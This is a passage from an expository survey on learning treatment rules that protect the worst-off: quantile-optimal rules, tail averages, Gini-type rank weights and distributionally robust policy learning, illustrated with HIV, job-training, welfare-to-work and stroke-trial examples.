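To estimate the quantile for a given rule, the analyst weights past cases by inverse propensity, as when estimating the mean, and takes the quantile of the weighted outcomes. This requires no model of the outcomes. The analyst then searches among rules that treat anyone whose weighted sum of features passes a threshold, and chooses the one with the highest estimate.

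Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference from the mean with a single feature X, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Without treatment, a person's outcome is normally distributed with mean 1 + X and standard deviation 1. Treatment adds 3 − 5X to the mean, so it helps on average if X is below 0.6. It also raises the standard deviation to 2 + 2X.

| Rule | Mean | Quantile at level 0.25 | Quantile at level 0.10 |
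|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Treat if X ≤ 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.33 |
| Treat if X ≤ 0.5 | 2.37 | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| Treat if X ≤ 0.6 (mean-optimal) | 2.40 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| Treat everyone | 2.00 | −0.02 | −2.29 |

The mean-optimal rule leaves the 0.10 quantile lower than treating nobody would. Stopping at 0.5 instead of 0.6 lowers the mean by only 0.03 and raises the 0.10 quantile by 0.23.

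Most of the later methods describe the quantile-optimal rule in another way. Let q* be the highest quantile that any allowed rule can reach. The quantile-optimal rule is the one that puts the largest share of people above q*. If nothing restricts the rule, it treats a person exactly when treatment raises that person's chance of ending up above q*. In the example, q* at level 0.10 is about 0.35. For someone with X = 0.4, treatment adds a point on average but raises the chance of falling below 0.35 from 15% to 23%, so the quantile-optimal rule does not treat them. Its cut-off is about 0.3, half that of the mean-optimal rule.

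The conflict in this example comes entirely from the change in spread. If treatment shifted outcomes without changing their spread, the same unrestricted rule would be best for the mean and for every quantile. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) includes a simulated scenario where this happens. An analyst who finds that treatment mostly shifts outcomes can probably use the simpler mean-based methods.

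Wang and colleagues also apply their method to 562 HIV patients from a randomised trial, all of whom had previously taken the drug AZT. The rule uses body weight and initial CD4 immune cell count to choose between a second drug, ddI, alone and ddI with AZT. The outcome is the CD4 count after about 96 weeks. Under the trial's random assignment, the mean was 355 and the lower quartile 237. Under the mean-optimal rule, the estimated mean rises to 404 but the lower quartile falls to 219. Under the rule that maximises the lower quartile, the estimated quartile rises to 263 but the mean falls to 347.

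These estimates probably overstate how well each rule does on its own criterion, because the analysts chose the rules using the same patients. A simulation in the same paper used 500 people, and the estimated 0.10 quantile under the chosen rule averaged 1.75, although no rule in the class could exceed 1.55.

### Why the cut-off is hard to pin down

Wang and colleagues prove that the coefficients of the estimated rule approach those of the best rule at a rate of n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes eight times as many people rather than four times as many.

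A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. Moving a cut-off by a small distance δ changes the treatment of a share of people proportional to δ. These people are close to the point where the two actions are equally good, so the loss for each is also proportional to δ, and the total loss is about δ². The analyst can estimate this loss only from the roughly nδ people in the sample whom the two rules treat differently, and the estimate has an error of about √(δ/n). The analyst can't tell the rules apart until δ² exceeds √(δ/n), which happens when δ is about n^(−1/3).

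The same calculation suggests that the slow rate does little harm to the people the rule applies to. A cut-off that is off by n^(−1/3) lowers the objective by only about n^(−2/3), which is less than the usual 1/√n. Wang and colleagues also prove that the error in the estimate of q* shrinks at the usual rate. However, the errors in the coefficients do not follow a normal distribution, so the standard confidence intervals are wrong. This matters to anyone who wants to interpret the cut-off, such as a doctor who asks whether the data support a limit of 60 kg.

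The rate comes from the sharp boundary between treated and untreated people, not from the use of quantiles. Wang and colleagues show that it also applies to mean-optimal rules of the same form.

### Finding the rule by repeated classification

The estimated quantile is a jagged function of the rule's coefficients, with many local peaks. Xia, Zhang and Kong (2025), in *A sequential classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes*, report a simulation in which the 2018 method failed to find the highest peak 61.5% of the time. The mean is an average of one score per person, so an analyst can avoid this problem by turning the search into a weighted classification problem. That step doesn't work directly for a quantile, which isn't an average of per-person scores.

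But the share of people above a fixed bar is an average, and Xia and colleagues build their method on this. For the quantile at level 0.10, the analyst starts with a bar halfway between the lowest and highest observed outcomes and trains a classifier to find the rule that puts the most people above it. If more than 90% of people would clear the bar under that rule, the bar is too low and the analyst repeats the step in the upper half of the interval. If fewer than 90% would, the analyst repeats it in the lower half. The search stops when the bar is close enough to q*, and the last classifier is the rule.

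*Interactive Q-learning for Probabilities and Quantiles* (2014) had already used the link between quantiles and the probability of exceeding a threshold, in a method for two-stage treatments that needs a correct model of how outcomes are distributed. Xia and colleagues use doubly robust scores, which combine a model of the probability of treatment with a model of the probability of exceeding the threshold, and only one of the two has to be correct. Each round of their method solves a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one.

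The classifier can also draw curved boundaries, which matters more here than for the mean. When the average outcome, the average gain from treatment and the spread are all linear in the features, the mean-optimal rule has a straight boundary, but the quantile-optimal rule generally has a curved one.

When few people are near the boundary, the quantile under the estimated rule approaches the best possible quantile at a rate close to n^(−1/3). Xia and colleagues show that an analyst who knew q* in advance would do about as well. The similarity to the earlier rate is a coincidence, because this rate bounds the loss in the quantile itself for a much more flexible set of rules, while the 2018 result concerns the coefficients of a linear rule.

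Outcomes that take only a few values, such as counts or disease stages, cause further problems. Xia and colleagues found that the error of the 2018 method did not shrink as the sample grew, because its estimate of a quantile is unreliable when many people share the same value. Many rules also tie for the best quantile, and the method may choose one with a needlessly low mean. To fix these problems, they spread the people who share a value evenly over the interval between that value and the next one down, so that the quantile changes gradually from one rule to the next. They prove that any rule that maximises the smoothed quantile also maximises the original one.

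Yes-or-no outcomes are the extreme case, since a quantile can then only be 0 or 1. If 1 means survival, the quantile at level 0.25 is 1 when fewer than 25% of patients die and 0 otherwise. A rule with a death rate of 1% ties with a rule at 24%, and a rule at 26% ties with one at 90%. Smoothing breaks these ties in favour of the lower death rate, so the method then maximizes mean survival. The tail average doesn't help either. At share α and death rate d, it equals 1 − d/α when d is at most α, and 0 otherwise, so it ranks rules as the mean does until the death rate reaches α, and all rules above that tie. An institution that wants to protect the low end of survival has to compare the survival rates of groups, as RISE does with its cells.

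### The tail average and its dual

For a rule d, let F_d⁻¹(t) be the quantile at level t of the outcomes it produces. The tail average at share α is the average of all the quantiles up to α:

W_α(d) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F_d⁻¹(t) dt

For rule P, the quantile is 0 up to level 0.1 and 6 from there to 0.2, so the tail average at α = 0.2 is 3. At α = 0.15 the formula counts half of the second person, and the tail average is 2. At α = 1 the tail average is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the lowest outcome. The tail average also equals the lowest mean of any subgroup containing at least a share α of the population.

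An analyst who estimated the formula directly would have to sort people by outcome all over again for every rule. The dual form avoids this:

W_α(d) = max over η of { E[min(Y(d) − η, 0)] / α + η }

Y(d) is a person's outcome under the rule, and η is a threshold. The expression min(Y(d) − η, 0) is 0 for people at or above the threshold and the negative of their shortfall for people below it.

With α = 0.2 and η = 6, one person is below the bar under rule P, with a shortfall of 6. The average over ten people is −0.6, dividing by 0.2 gives −3, and adding η gives 3. Under rule Q, two people are below the bar, with shortfalls of 2 and 1, and the same steps give −0.3, −1.5 and 4.5. Both results match the table.

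No other bar gives a higher result. Raising the bar by one point adds 1 to the expression and subtracts 0.5 for each person below the bar, because 1/10 divided by 0.2 is 0.5. The expression therefore rises while fewer than two people, or 20% of the ten, are below the bar, and it reaches its maximum at the 0.2 quantile. For P, any bar from 6 to 7 gives the maximum of 3, and for Q, any bar from 5 to 6 gives 4.5.

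For a fixed η, the dual is an ordinary average over people, so the methods for the mean-optimal rule apply again. An unrestricted rule would then treat everyone whose expected shortfall below η is smaller with treatment than without it.

The tail-average rule and the quantile-optimal rule can make different decisions for the same person. In the example of Wang and colleagues, with a bar of 0.33, treating someone with X = 0.2 raises their average outcome by 2 and cuts their chance of ending up below the bar from 19% to 12%. But treatment also spreads outcomes out, so the bad results that remain are worse, and the expected shortfall rises from 0.11 to 0.14. The mean-optimal and quantile-optimal rules treat this person, but the tail-average rule doesn't. At level 0.10, the cut-off on X works out at about 0.17 for the tail average, compared with 0.3 for the quantile and 0.6 for the mean.

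Fan and colleagues simulated nearly the same example with a million people and found that the tail-average rule gave the most concentrated outcomes of the rules they compared. Both very good and very bad outcomes became rarer.

Without restrictions, RISE can choose the best action separately at each value of X. The tail average doesn't allow this, because its cutoff η depends on everyone's outcomes. If a new programme lifts one group out of the tail, η changes, and the best action for an unrelated group may change too.

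Using the tail average also removes the advantage of lotteries. In the RISE example, a lottery over actions could raise the lowest group average because a group average combines the outcomes of people who win the draw and people who lose it. The tail average counts the losers at their actual outcomes. For any η, the dual expression for a lottery between two rules is a weighted average of the expressions for the two rules, so the lottery's tail average can't exceed that of the better rule.

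### Estimating it, and the price of a small α

Fan and colleagues estimate the dual with doubly robust scores. Let Lᵢ = min(Yᵢ − η, 0) for person i, let m_η(x, a) be a model's prediction of L for people with features x under action a, and let p(a|x) be the probability that such people got action a. Each person's score is

gᵢ = [ m_η(Xᵢ, d(Xᵢ)) + (1{Aᵢ = d(Xᵢ)} / p(Aᵢ|Xᵢ)) × (Lᵢ − m_η(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) ] / α + η

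The first term is minus the predicted shortfall under the rule, and the second is the usual doubly robust correction. The analyst cross-fits the models, averages the scores, and chooses the rule and η that together give the highest average.

Qi, Pang and Liu had proposed a method for learning rules with the same objective in 2023 (a different Qi from the co-author of Fan and Xu). As Fan and colleagues describe it, the earlier method assumes that the analyst knows the treatment probabilities, as in a trial, and replaces the objective with a smoother approximation that is easier to optimise. Fan and colleagues allow for estimated probabilities and optimise the original objective by simulated annealing. This technique tries random changes to the rule and sometimes accepts a worse one, less often as the search goes on, to avoid getting stuck on a local peak. In practice it finds only an approximate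 maximum. Fan and colleagues also add an explicit bound on regret and confidence intervals for the best attainable tail average.

The learned policies' regret, measured in the tail average, shrinks at the same √(v/n) rate as for the mean, but with a constant that grows like 1/α. The dual divides every estimated shortfall by α, which also magnifies the estimation errors. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this growth to having less data, since only a share α of the sample is informative about the tail. With 10,000 people and α = 0.05, the estimate depends on about 500 of them.

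The factor 1/α is an upper bound and may be too pessimistic. An average over nα people normally has an error proportional to 1/√(nα), which grows only like 1/√α as α shrinks. A general lower bound by Kitagawa and Tetenov, which covers the tail average, grows at the same rate. For the least favourable populations, the true factor lies between 1/√α and 1/α, so getting the same guarantee for the worst-off tenth as for the mean would take between 10 and 100 times as many people.

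Fan and colleagues tested the estimator on a synthetic population of a million people, modelled on a job-training trial. The best attainable average for the worst-off quarter was $1,119, and with samples of 2,000 the estimate was $192 too high. For the worst-off 80%, the true value was $9,475 and the estimate was $211 too high. With samples of 10,000, the error for the worst-off quarter fell to $44. A small α makes the estimate much less accurate relative to the true value, so an analyst with a few thousand records should probably not set α far below a quarter.

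### Weights that fall with rank

The tail average gives the same weight to everyone in the worst-off share α and no weight to anyone else. Under rule P, taking a point from the second-lowest person and giving it to the lowest would change 0 and 6 into 1 and 5, but the average of the worst-off 20% would still be 3. Only a transfer between the tail and the rest changes the average. Welfare economists usually want an objective to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, which counts any transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person as an improvement, as long as it doesn't change their ranks.

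Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018; journal version 2021) choose rules by objectives that satisfy this principle in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice*. They weight each person's outcome, with weights that fall as the person's rank rises, and average the results. In the best-known case, the weight at rank t is 2(1 − t), where t runs from 0 for the worst-off person to 1 for the best-off. The weighted average then equals the mean outcome multiplied by one minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality.

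For ten people, these weights fall from 0.19 for the lowest outcome to 0.01 for the highest. Rule P scores 6.06 and rule Q scores 6.01, so the Gini objective ranks P slightly higher even though P leaves somebody with an outcome of 0. With steeper weights of 5(1 − t)⁴, P scores 4.0 and Q scores 5.0.

Fan and colleagues show how these objectives relate to the tail average. With weights of (k − 1)(1 − t)^(k−2), where k is above 2, the rank-weighted objective is a blend of tail averages at every share α, in which W_α has the weight

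(k − 1)(k − 2) · α · (1 − α)^(k−3)

The standard Gini has k = 3 and weight 2α. This weight is largest at α = 1, where the tail average is the mean, so P can still win. The steeper version has k = 6, and its weight peaks at α = 0.25. Transfers between any two ranks count in the blend because some α always falls between them, and the tail average at that α rises.

Kitagawa and Tetenov bound the regret for each of these objectives by a constant times the weight on the lowest rank times √(v/n). That weight is 2 for the standard Gini, 5 for the steeper version and 1/α for the tail average. The steeper version and the average of the worst-off 20% therefore have the same bound and, by this measure, are about equally hard to estimate, so the choice between them can rest on whether transfers within the tail matter. Inequality can also enter as a constraint, as in Fang, Liu and Pang's *Treatment learning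 with Gini constraints* (2025).

With a rank-based objective, the best rule can depend on who pays for the programme, whereas with the mean only the total cost matters. Charging each trainee for the course lowers outcomes at particular ranks, while spreading the cost equally over the population lowers every outcome by the same amount.

The analyst must also decide who counts as the population. Kitagawa and Tetenov rank only the people in their study, but say that policymakers are more likely to care about inequality in society as a whole. The choice can change the objective. Suppose that everyone eligible for a training scheme would stay among the poorest fifth of the country under any rule. An average over the country's worst-off 20% then weights them all equally, so the best rule is the one that gives them the highest mean outcome. If the analyst ranks only the eligible, the same objective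 counts only the poorest fifth of that group.

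## Protection against subgroups nobody has named

The tail average ranks people only by outcome, but it also protects groups. Suppose a tenth of a population shares some disadvantage that nobody recorded. The worst-off tenth has the lowest average outcome of any tenth, so if a rule gives them an average of 5, the hidden group averages at least 5.

Statisticians usually describe this protection as a game between two players. The learner picks a decision rule d. An imaginary adversary then looks through an ambiguity set, a collection of populations near the one in the data, and picks the population Q in which that rule does worst. Distributionally robust learning chooses the rule with the best result after the adversary's move:

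maximise over d { min over Q in the set of E_Q[Y(d)] }

Here E_Q is the average in population Q. If the set contains only the population in the data, the chosen rule is the mean-optimal one. The adversary is just a way to compute a guarantee that the rule's average is at least the minimum in every population in the set.

### Why the tail average protects hidden groups

The adversary can change only how much each person in the data counts. Each person has a weight w, which can't be negative and averages 1 across the population. To make a subgroup with a share s of the population into the whole population, the adversary gives its members weight 1/s and everyone else weight 0. If s is at least α, no weight is above 1/α.

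Now take any weights that stay at or below 1/α, and any threshold η. Then

E[wY] = η + E[w(Y − η)] ≥ η + E[w · min(Y − η, 0)] ≥ η + E[min(Y − η, 0)] / α

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The first inequality drops the people above η, who can only raise the total. The second gives everyone below η the largest weight allowed, which can only lower the total. The last expression is the dual form of the tail average from the previous section. The inequality holds for every η, including the one that makes this expression largest, so E[wY] is at least W_α. The worst-off share α is a subgroup of the permitted size, and its average is W_α. The tail average is therefore the lowest mean of any subgroup with a share of at least α.

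In the previous section's example of ten people, any group of two or more therefore averages at least 3 under rule P and at least 4.5 under rule Q. The guarantee doesn't cover a single person, and someone gets 0 under P.

Fan and colleagues describe the same set in terms of mixtures. It contains every population that could make up at least a share α of the population in the data, with some other population making up the rest.

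### Three ways to limit the adversary

The tail set, also called the CVaR set, caps individual weights, but other limits are possible. The chi-squared set keeps the average of (w − 1)² at or below a radius ρ, and the KL set, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does the same for the average of w · log w. At ρ = 0 the adversary cannot change anything, and a larger ρ allows populations that differ more from the data.

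A radius such as 1.6 is hard to interpret on its own, but an analyst can translate it into a subgroup size. The table gives the smallest radius at which a set includes every subgroup of share α. Its last two columns show the lowest averages the adversary can reach for rules P and Q when α = 0.2.

| Set | Limit on the weights | Radius that admits every subgroup of share α | Rule P | Rule Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
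| Tail (CVaR) | none above 1/α | not needed | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Chi-squared | average of (w − 1)² at most ρ | 1/α − 1 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| KL | average of w · log w at most ρ | log(1/α) | 1.1 | 4.3 |

The tail set contains only the subgroups of share α and mixtures of them. The other two sets contain all of these and more, so their minimum is lower for the same rule. The tail adversary gives everyone below a threshold the same weight. The chi-squared adversary gives people more weight the further they are below a threshold, and the KL adversary's weights grow exponentially as outcomes fall. At a radius of 0.4, the KL adversary can make 1% of the population count as 19%, while the tail adversary with α = 0.3 can make it count as only 3.3%. The tail set therefore suits an analyst who wants to protect every group above a certain size.

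### What the adversary may reweight

So far the adversary has reweighted people according to their outcomes. Other methods let it change only the mix of features X, only the outcomes of people with the same X, or only the proportions of recorded groups.

Suppose a town has equal numbers of younger and older people, with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. The rule can use only age, but the training data also include sex. Three possible training programmes each give half the town an outcome of 14 and the other half 4, so each has a mean of 9. The table shows the lowest average an adversary can reach by at most doubling the weight of whatever it is allowed to reweight.

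| Who gets 14 and who gets 4 | People, by outcome | Mix of ages | Outcomes within each age | Mix of sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people 14, younger people 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Men 14, women 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| A random half 14, the rest 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

Suppose everyone gets 8 without a programme. An institution that guards against any reweighting of people would reject all three programmes, including the one where chance alone determines who loses. This adversary can choose any reweighting available to the others, so guarding against it gives the broadest and most cautious guarantee.

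Reweighting ages guards against the rule doing badly in a town with a different age mix. This protection changes nothing if the institution can use any rule, because picking the better action at each age is best for every age mix. In the first row, that means training older people and leaving younger people at 8. Robustness to the mix of features therefore matters only when a budget or a simplicity requirement forces the rule to give different kinds of people the same action.

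Reweighting outcomes within each age guards against a change in how people with the same features respond, for example if the main local employer stops hiring. Reweighting the sexes guards against a different mix of recorded groups. If the adversary can shift the group shares freely enough, it can put all the weight on the worst-off group, and the learner's best reply is the max-min rule over the recorded groups. Reweighting whole groups doesn't give extra weight to people just because they were unlucky, but it can't protect a group that nobody recorded.

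Reweighting cannot produce an outcome that is absent from the data. Everyone gets 8 without a programme, so the value of having no programme stays 8 against every adversary in the table, however much the local economy changes.

### From prediction to decision rules

These methods came to policy learning from machine prediction. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) starts from products such as speech recognisers, which can be accurate on average and still fail people with a minority accent. Those people stop using the product, so the company gets less data from them and the next version serves them even worse. In one simulation, a classifier trained for average accuracy began with two groups of equal size and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from one of the groups was left. Training against the worst case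 kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

Their method needs no group labels, only a lower bound α on the share of the smallest group. They set the chi-squared radius to (1/α − 1)², which is larger than necessary. The weights w for any such group are at most 1/α and average 1, so the average of w² is at most 1/α, and a radius of 1/α − 1 is enough. For a group of one tenth, this means 9 instead of 81. A radius of 81 admits subgroups as small as 1.2%, so the model protects much smaller groups than intended.

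Sagawa and colleagues (2020) returned to recorded groups and trained models on whichever group had the highest loss. They found that this improves results for the worst group on new data only with strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), kept the groups hidden but averaged the loss among people with the same features before taking the tail, so that chance differences among those people no longer count. Hardly any two people have the same features when the features are continuous, so the method also requires the adversary's weights to change smoothly with X.

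Si and colleagues applied the approach to decision rules in 2020. They let the joint distribution of features and outcomes vary within a KL set and assumed that the treatment probabilities were known. Mo, Qi and Liu (2021) let only the distribution of features vary, within a chi-squared set. Kallus and colleagues (2022) extended the KL version to cases where the analyst has to estimate the treatment probabilities.

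### Mandal's method

Mandal (October 2026) treats the KL, chi-squared and tail sets together. The adversary reweights the features but leaves τ(x) fixed. The objective is the worst case of the rule's advantage, E_Q[(2d(X) − 1)τ(X)], which adds the effect for people the rule treats and subtracts it for people it leaves untreated. The adversary therefore puts more weight on people the rule harms, not on people with low outcomes.

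The algorithm splits the records into three equal parts. It fits a model of outcomes on one part and a model of treatment probabilities on another, in both cases minimising the error in the least favourable reweighted population. On the third, it computes the doubly robust scores Γᵢ and searches for the rule with the highest weighted average of (2d(Xᵢ) − 1)Γᵢ after the adversary has chosen the weights.

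For a given rule, finding those weights is an easy convex problem. Finding the best rule is harder, because an exact search over decision trees of depth two or more is generally computationally infeasible. Mandal uses fictitious play. In each round, the learner fits a tree to the current weights by weighted classification, and the adversary then picks new weights against the average of all the trees so far. After ten rounds, the analyst keeps the tree with the best worst-case performance.

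The regret, measured in the worst-case advantage, is at most a constant times

(M/κ) · [ n^(−(β+γ)) + F · √(p · log n / n) ]

M is the range of the outcomes, κ is the lowest probability of either action, and p is the number of parameters that define a rule. The errors of the outcome model and the probability model shrink like n^(−β) and n^(−γ). If β + γ is at least ½, the bound shrinks at close to the usual rate of n^(−1/2). The bound assumes that treatment probabilities change smoothly with the rule's parameters, so it doesn't cover trees with sharp cut-offs.

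The factor F grows as the set gets larger. Mandal gives it as 1/α for the tail set, √(3 + 2ρ) for the chi-squared set and e^ρ for the KL set. For the tail set, F could be smaller. No weight exceeds 1/(αn) and the weights add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1/(αn). The same proof then gives 1/√α, which is the lower end of the range found for the tail average in the previous section.

For the KL set, e^ρ is too small. The proof assumes that no one's weight can exceed e^ρ/n, but at a radius of 0.6 the adversary can give one person out of 10,000 a tenth of the total weight. The bound for the KL set therefore needs an extra condition that limits the weights, such as the one Mandal imposes for the faster rate described below.

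In the version for known groups, the adversary changes only the shares of recorded groups, not the mix of people within them. The analyst fits separate models for each group, and each group's model error enters the bound in proportion to the share the adversary gives that group. Small groups tend to have the largest errors, so Mandal recommends collecting more data on them or, failing that, improving their models. The tail limit α caps each group's share. At α = 0.3, a group that makes up 5% of the data can count for at most 17%. The method becomes a full max-min rule only when α is no larger than the share of the smallest group.

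### A faster rate when few effects are near zero

As with the mean-optimal rule, regret can shrink faster when few people have a treatment effect near zero. The margin parameter m measures how rare such people are. For some constant c and all t up to c, the share of people with |τ(x)| at most t is no more than (t/c)^m. Under this condition, the statistical part of the regret shrinks like n^(−(1+m)/(2+m)), up to logarithmic factors. This rate approaches n^(−1/2) as m approaches 0, equals n^(−2/3) at m = 1, and is close to 1/n for large m.

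The basic algorithm can't reach these rates because it tunes the adversary's weights on the same sample it uses to score the rule, which makes its estimate of the worst case too high on average by order 1/√n. Mandal removes most of this error by working with the dual, which has two tuning numbers much like the threshold η of the tail average. The analyst estimates them on one part of the data and scores the rules on another. The estimates are still off by about 1/√n, but they are close to the top of a smooth curve, where a small error changes the curve's height by only about the square of that error, or 1/n.

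The faster rate holds for the KL set and, if the radius is small, for the chi-squared set. Mandal leaves the tail set open because its dual isn't smooth enough. For both sets, the proof assumes that the list of allowed rules includes the ideal rule, which treats exactly the people for whom τ(x) is above zero. That rule is best in every reweighted population, for the same reason as in the age example, so the robust learner and the ordinary learner have the same target rule. The faster rate is therefore proved only where the protection is unnecessary, at least in large samples.

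### The welfare-to-work test

Mandal tested the method on simulated data modelled on GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme, with age, schooling, past earnings, sex and marital status as features. The training data came from 400 people in each of three counties (Riverside, San Diego and Tulare), and the test data came from 1,500 people in each of three others (Alameda, Butte and Los Angeles). The rules were trees of depth two. The radius was 0.4 for the KL and chi-squared sets, and α was 0.3 for the tail set. The results are averages over 12 random repetitions.

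The simulation reverses the effect of schooling between the two sets of counties. For a person of average age with two more years of schooling than the county average, treatment raises the chance of employment by 36 percentage points in Riverside and lowers it by 17 in Alameda. Mandal reports that the tail and KL versions did better than ordinary learning in the training counties, and that the tail version also did significantly better in test counties such as Alameda and Butte.

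The guarantee can't explain the result in the test counties. The ambiguity set contains populations with a different mix of features but the same τ(x). In all of them more schooling means a larger gain from treatment, so no reweighting of people in Riverside, San Diego and Tulare matches Alameda.

The result in the training counties suggests another explanation. No allowed rule has a higher average there than the mean-optimal rule, so a robust learner can beat the ordinary learner's average only if the ordinary learner failed to find that rule. This could easily happen with 1,200 noisy records and an approximate search. Training against the worst case may have kept the trees from fitting noise, and a tree that relies less on schooling also does less harm where the effect of schooling reverses. The test is therefore some evidence that robust training makes the choice of rule more stable in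 small samples.

The test also doesn't show which set works best. By the conversion above, the KL set at 0.4 admits every subgroup that makes up at least 67% of the population. The chi-squared set admits every subgroup of at least 56% (Mandal halves the average of (w − 1)²), and the tail set admits every subgroup of at least 30%. The tail set may have done best only because it allowed for much smaller subgroups.

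### When the outcomes themselves change

An institution can often see the features of the people in a new place before it applies a rule there. It can then reweight its old records to match and has no need to guard against every possible mix. How those people will respond is unknown until the rule is in use. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (a different Wang from the one behind the 2018 quantile method), therefore hold the mix of features fixed and let only the outcomes given X change:

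maximise E_X [ min over Q within KL radius δ of E_Q( Y(d(X)) | X ) ]

This has the same form as the RISE objective. RISE takes its worst case over a recorded attribute, while here the adversary can reweight the outcomes at each X in any way the radius allows.

For normally distributed outcomes, the KL adversary lowers the mean by √(2δ) standard deviations, so a treatment that makes outcomes more variable needs a higher mean outcome to be chosen. In the previous section's example, where treatment helps people with low X but spreads outcomes out, the robust rule at δ = 0.1 treats people with X up to about 0.43. This cut-off lies between the one that maximizes the average of the worst-off tenth (0.17) and the one that maximizes the mean (0.6). An adversary that could reweight only X would leave the cut-off at 0.6.

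Estimation is harder than for the tail average because the two dual numbers now vary with X. They depend on the rule only through the action it assigns at that X. Wang, Ren and colleagues therefore estimate them once for each action, which is enough for every rule on the list. Their regret bound shrinks like 1/√n, and they prove that no method can do better in general.

They compared their learner with the 2020 method of Si and colleagues, which lets features and outcomes shift together, after adapting it to this setting. With between 7,500 and 19,500 simulated records and δ = 0.1, the estimated worst-case value was 0.16 to 0.17 for the new learner and 0.05 to 0.06 for the older one. The gap was much smaller when they drew random populations at distance δ from the original and took the worst result, which was about 0.21 to 0.22 for the new learner and 0.19 to 0.20 for the older one. The random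 draws are a weaker test because they probably miss the worst population, but they may be closer to what an institution would meet in practice.

A second test used data on French job-seekers and measured whether they were re-employed within six months. Because this outcome is yes-or-no, the adversary lowers every success rate but never changes which action has the higher one, so an unrestricted rule would be the same with or without protection. Any difference in that test must come from restricting the rules to decision trees or from estimation.

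*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses separate sets for features and outcomes, each with its own radius. It measures distance by optimal transport, which totals the moves needed to turn one distribution of people into another. The analyst sets how much each move counts, so a move between two clinically similar states can count for little and a move to a very different state for a lot. Unlike reweighting, a move can produce an outcome that nobody in the data had. The method also subtracts a safety margin from each estimate, with a larger margin where the data are thin. The data therefore need to cover only the actions that the best robust rule would use, but they must include every kind of person.

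They tested this on the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned 19,435 patients to combinations of aspirin and heparin, a blood thinner. They split patients into four types by age and consciousness, and defined success as being alive and independent after six months. Rules could give heparin to at most 30% of patients, averaged over the four types. In four countries held out for testing, the estimated success rate was 43.4% under the robust rule and 36.3% under the same learner with both radii set to zero.

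The 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points. It is probably too narrow for this question, because Luong and colleagues resampled hospitals but kept the four countries fixed, so it leaves out how much the gain would vary in other countries.

The outcome radius probably contributed little to this gain. With the cost they chose, the adversary lowers each success rate by the same 5 percentage points, which leaves the ranking of treatments unchanged unless a rate is near zero. The radius for patient types can matter, because the limit on heparin links the decisions for the four types. In another experiment, on clicks at a fashion shop, Luong and colleagues allowed any rule, and they note that the radius for features then had no effect on the choice.

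### Choosing the radius

The radius can be set by deciding whom to protect. An institution that wants a guarantee for every group making up at least a tenth of the population should set α = 0.1 in the tail set, whatever the data show. A radius meant to cover changes in a labour market over five years can't be set this way, because it depends on how much the market will change.

Past differences between places are a better guide to that kind of change. Luong and colleagues started from the differences in patient mix among the training countries. They then tested 36 combinations of costs and radii, holding out each of 13 countries in turn, and chose the combination with the highest average success rate across those countries. The best radius for patient types was twice the reference value.

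This procedure chooses the radius that does best on average in new places, which may be smaller than the one that protects the worst of them. An institution that wants to protect the worst place could score each radius by its result in the worst held-out country, though with 13 countries that score would be noisy. Mandal leaves the choice to the analyst and suggests a small sample from the target population or the differences between sites as possible guides.

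### Is the tail a disadvantaged group?

The guarantee for hidden groups is a lower bound on each group's average outcome, and the actual average may be far above it. So a rule can raise the bound and still make a disadvantaged group worse off.

Suppose a disadvantaged minority makes up 20% of a population. Under one rule, everyone in the minority gets 5, a quarter of the majority gets 2, and the rest of the majority gets 12. Under another, everyone in the minority gets 4 and everyone in the majority gets 9. The worst-off 20% average 2 under the first rule, where they all belong to the majority, and 4 under the second, where they are the minority. The tail average therefore favours the second rule, even though it lowers the minority's outcome from 5 to 4 and the overall mean from 8.6 to 8.

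Hashimoto and colleagues recognise this problem. Their bound is tight when everyone within a group has the same loss, but loose when a group that does well on average includes some people who do badly. The method then tries to reduce the losses of a group that was already doing well.

They also ran a test with real demographic labels, which they used to evaluate the results but not to train the models. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, with different proportions of each. Then 1,000 online workers each retyped tweets in one dialect using one of the systems. The researchers used the workers' ratings to simulate how the user base would change over time. For African-American English, training against the worst case raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep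 using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

So the method helped the intended group without using any labels. But autocomplete is a favourable case, because dialect directly affects how hard a tweet is to predict. The workers were also assigned a dialect and did not necessarily speak it. Their comments suggest that they particularly valued slang completions, which the training loss did not specifically reward, so part of the gain may have come from a mismatch between the loss and what users like.

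Outcomes such as earnings or survival depend much more on chance, so the tail is likely to overlap less with any particular group. Averaging outcomes among people with similar features before taking the tail, as Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong do with prediction losses, removes some of that chance, but it can't help a group whose recorded features look like everyone else's.

An analyst who has group labels for even a small sample can check how much a group overlaps with the tail. If the group makes up 20% of the sample and 22% of the tail, the method is mostly protecting other people. If it makes up 60% of the tail, the tail is a reasonable stand-in for the group, at least under the rule checked. The tail changes with the rule, so the analyst needs to repeat the check for each rule.

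Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the minorities implied by their method may differ from groups known to suffer from historical and social bias. They consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

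## Low outcomes or harmful effects

The tail average, the quantile-optimal rule and RISE all depend on people's outcomes, but none depends on how a person's outcome compares with what the same person would have had under the other action. "Worst-off" can also mean the people a treatment harms, who may not be the people with low outcomes.

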